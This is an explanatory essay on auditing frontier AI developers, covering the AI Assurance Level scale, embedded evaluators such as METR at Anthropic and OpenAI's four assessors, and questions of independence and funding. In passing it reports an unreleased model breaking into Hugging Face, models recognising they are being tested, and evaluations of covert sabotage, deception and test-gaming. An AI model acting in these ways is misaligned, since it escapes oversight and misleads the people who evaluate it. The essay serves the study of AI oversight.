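The records that would best separate good models from bad are on the developer's computers. Outsiders can examine these records only with the developer's permission, and anyone who relies on their report needs to know how much the developer let them see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a scale for this, the AI Assurance Level (AAL), which grades from 1 to 4 how much confidence an audit of an AI developer can support.

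### From AAL-1 to AAL-4

The proposal covers developers of "frontier" AI, meaning models no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims using information it doesn't publish, and would judge its practices against its own policies, the law and best practice. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditors take on trust:

| Level | What the auditors do | Recommended for |
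|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on information from the company and report mainly on a particular system | Frontier developers in general, as a starting point |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | The developers closest to the state of the art, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and assess the full range of systems, procedures and risks | Pilots only |
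| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Pilots only, after AAL-3 |

AAL-1 matched the best existing practice when Brundage and colleagues published their paper. They consider the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

Suppose a developer says it never trained its model on a particular safety test. At AAL-1, the auditors might read the developer's description of its training data. At AAL-2, they might search the data themselves and interview the engineers. Either check could miss a separate training run that the developer had hidden. To rule that out, the auditors would probably have to account for all the developer's computing power, including any it hadn't mentioned.

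Auditors should get more access at higher assurance levels. This can include access to the model's internals, the training process, records of management decisions and interviews with staff. For the most sensitive material, a few auditors might read it on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI tool might summarise it for them. The auditors would then have to check the summary, especially if the company's own model wrote it.

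Audit findings about AI can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list its assumptions and to expire automatically when one of them is no longer true. For example, a finding that a company monitors all its internal AI agents would expire when the company started using an unmonitored one. Auditors would review governance periodically, look again after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for things that change faster.

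### Avoiding another checklist

Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". To prevent this, they mainly propose giving auditors more freedom than a Common Criteria laboratory has. Auditors would follow a standard process but choose their own measures, and could widen the audit if something worried them. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The paper also calls for public research on the quality of audits and for standards that change in response to real-world outcomes. Shapiro found that the Common Criteria lacked this kind of feedback.

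This freedom makes audits harder to compare. Two auditors could both work at AAL-2 and measure different things, so a customer couldn't rank two developers by their results. The US Common Criteria scheme made the opposite choice when it replaced assurance levels with one set of requirements and tests for each type of product. For AI, freedom is probably better for now, because a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date and developers could train their models to pass it.

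The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour. All three organisations have since become assessors at OpenAI. They know the practical problems well, but they have an interest in audits becoming normal. The paper states that its contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

### AALs beside EALs

The closest precedent for an AAL is the evaluation assurance level (EAL) of the Common Criteria:

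| | EAL | AAL |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Seven | Four |
| Subject | One version of a product, in one configuration | Mainly one system at AAL-1; the whole developer at higher levels |
| Standard applied | The vendor's Security Target, sometimes based on a Protection Profile | The company's claims and policies, the law and best practice |
| What rises with the level | Design evidence, testing and the strength of the attacker that evaluators assume | Access, breadth and independence from the company's word |
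| Hardest opponent considered | An outsider with high attack potential | A developer that deceives its auditors |
| Method | Prescribed checks | A standard process with measures that the auditors choose |
| When a result lapses | When the certificate expires or the scheme withdraws it | When an assumption behind it fails |
| In use | All seven levels | AAL-1 describes existing practice; AAL-2 is a near-term goal |

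Common Criteria and the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ most in which adversary the evaluator considers. Common Criteria evaluators work out how an outsider might attack a firewall, but they rely on the vendor to disclose the firewall's components. At the higher AALs, auditors treat the company itself as a possible source of false evidence. This is sensible for AI because so much of the evidence exists only inside the company.

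Neither scale measures how safe the examined product or company is. An EAL certificate does mean that the product met its stated claims, since the scheme doesn't issue one otherwise. An AAL doesn't show that a company met its claims, because an audit report would give the level and the conclusions separately. For example, auditors could work at AAL-2 and conclude that the company's safeguards don't work.

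### Mistaking an AAL for a safety score

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two AI developers, Cedar and Rowan. Auditors examined Cedar at AAL-1 and found no serious problems. Other auditors examined Rowan at AAL-2 and found that a third of its internal AI agents ran without monitoring. If the hospital accepts only suppliers with "AAL-2 or better", it will reject Cedar and buy from Rowan.

Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, particularly for health and defence. The easiest requirement to draft is a minimum assurance level, but a developer could meet it by commissioning a deep audit and ignoring the findings. A safer rule would also specify which systems and risks the audit must cover, how recent it must be, and which findings disqualify a supplier until it has fixed them.

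A higher assurance level makes both good and bad results more informative, just as a test is more informative if unsound models can't detect it. If AAL-2 auditors clear as many well-run developers as AAL-1 auditors do but fewer badly run ones, the hospital should be more reassured by a clean AAL-2 report than by a clean AAL-1 report. It should also worry more about a bad AAL-2 report than a bad AAL-1 report, even though AAL-2 sounds better.

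People have already mistaken testing of AI models for audits. After METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, it had to explain that it hadn't audited either model. METR described these tests as informal pilots or research collaborations, done under confidentiality agreements, and said the work provided no meaningful oversight.

### METR inside Anthropic

Outside testers used to work mostly on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. They also don't show whether a company's monitoring covers all its internal models, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. The paper proposes placing evaluators inside the company.

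On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun to do this. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The team has six people, who use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as colleagues. The company also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

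Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes these terms and relays Anthropic's comparison of the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. The comparison is too favorable, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

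METR published findings from its work inside Anthropic on 5 November. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people had worked there for eleven weeks from 12 August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At 40 hours a week, that is about 1,100 hours, more than twice the time FedRAMP had spent on GCC High when it first ended its review. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal figures on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

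METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement, from an index that combines benchmark results, was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

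The factor of two matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling in the speed of progress, and some of its promises apply only beyond that threshold. In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

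METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Readers of the public report could easily have thought that Anthropic was well below the threshold, and only someone who had seen the private version could have corrected them. This is good evidence that inside access can reveal useful information.

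Readers still can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, particularly for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. In an earlier review of a sabotage risk report, METR (2026) counted only five redactions and thought that disclosing those passages wouldn't have helped the public much.

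Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from the November assessment, although the terms it announced in October limited redactions to narrow categories. This was perhaps because the work had started in August. METR's next report should show whether the narrower terms leave more evidence unredacted.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the different tasks of the programme's four assessors and some of the terms. One of the four assessors, Goodfire, is a company that studies the internal activity of models.

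| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; a further test of its monitoring is planned | METR sets its own priorities within the run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; a public report on released models only |
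| Goodfire | The internal activity of models in training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions. Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

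The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased at the time, so if Transluce found similar behaviour in another unreleased model, it could tell the committee but not the public.

Apollo Research faces a different restriction. It can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that monitoring had been off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or a record that showed the gap. Employees can be mistaken, so some check is reasonable, but this one lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of an embarrassing fact. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can't demand a redaction only because a finding is unfavourable.

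OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers commonly give vendors this time, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The case for delay is weaker when assessors find that a company's public claim was wrong, because there may be nothing for an attacker to exploit.

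Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of this. Transluce itself says its access isn't "employee-like". Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI hasn't kept the promise, but welcomes the programme because the partners are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily. The programme is a pilot, and Transluce expects broader access in a fuller assessment in early 2027.

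### How independent the assessors are

The questions about independence that apply to a SOC 2 auditor also apply here:

| Question | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which must also approve Transluce's individual staff |
| Who pays? | METR takes no payment but uses Anthropic's models free | METR and Transluce take no payment; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing and equipment |
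| Who decides what they see? | Anthropic, which gives them roughly the access of its own risk assessors | OpenAI, within a scope for each assessor |
| Can the developer stop publication? | No, but it can require redactions | It can request redactions and delays; Transluce can't publish results on internal models |
| Can the evaluator disclose what is missing? | Yes, and whether it affected the findings | Apollo Research and Transluce can |
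| Has the evaluator publicly disagreed with the developer? | Yes | Too early to tell for work that has only just begun |

METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic more than once. In its May review of an earlier Risk Report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. An evaluator that has criticised a company and then returned to review it again is more convincing than one that has never found fault.

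Evaluators who take no money from developers can still depend on them for access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* confirms that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, only access and free use of models. But METR needs that access to do the work, and it has arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A harsh report about Anthropic could make OpenAI less willing to give it access. The November findings suggest that this hasn't made METR timid, though a smaller evaluator with access from only one developer might be more cautious.

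Goodfire's position is less clear. According to a press report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. That work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it counts for less as an outside check.

None of these evaluators issues a certificate, so none faces the pressure that FedRAMP did when agencies were already using GCC High. But a developer can read a critical report and change nothing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate serious concerns. OpenAI's programme gives Transluce a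 way to escalate concerns, but its six weeks fall far short of the continuous assessment GovAI recommends.

### Changing who pays and who appoints

Free evaluations can't easily be extended to every developer, and when developers pay, they can again look for an auditor who will pass them easily. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, standardise auditors' terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and the industry. They also call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay.

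Insurance could make strict auditing profitable. An insurer has to pay for the damage, so it wants to find faults early, as the insurers behind Underwriters' Laboratories did with fire doors. It can also charge careless developers more. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and to require developers that sell to the state to have explicit AI cover. But insurers have few past AI claims to base prices on. An insurer's loss also stops at the policy limit, so one that has sold $1 billion of cover loses the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $1 trillion catastrophe. Insurance is therefore more promising for faulty code and stolen data than for the disasters that safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

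Developers could instead pay into a common pool, whose managers would choose and pay the auditors. An auditor would then receive the same fee whether or not the developer liked the report. But there are only a few large developers, and if they controlled the pool, they would share an interest in lenient audits. British banks ran their own certification scheme for PIN-entry devices, and it approved a terminal that researchers defeated with a paperclip. A pool would need contributions fixed by law and managers whom the developers can't remove.

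A regulator could also appoint the auditor directly, which would stop developers from choosing a lenient one. Picking an auditor from a list of accredited organisations takes less expertise than doing the audit, which helps answer the usual objection that governments lack the necessary staff and speed. The National Security Agency's own evaluations were so slow that an AI developer would have replaced the model several times before one finished. The list would be short at present, and METR already works at two of the largest developers.

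Someone would still have to oversee the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Common Criteria authorities have a similar power over laboratories but have been reluctant to use it. A new body might be even more reluctant if removing one auditor left several developers without any. It could also repeat a sample of audits and publish the differences, a milder penalty that it could use more often. Repeating an audit would require the evidence that developers redact, so their agreements with evaluators would have to give the oversight body access too.
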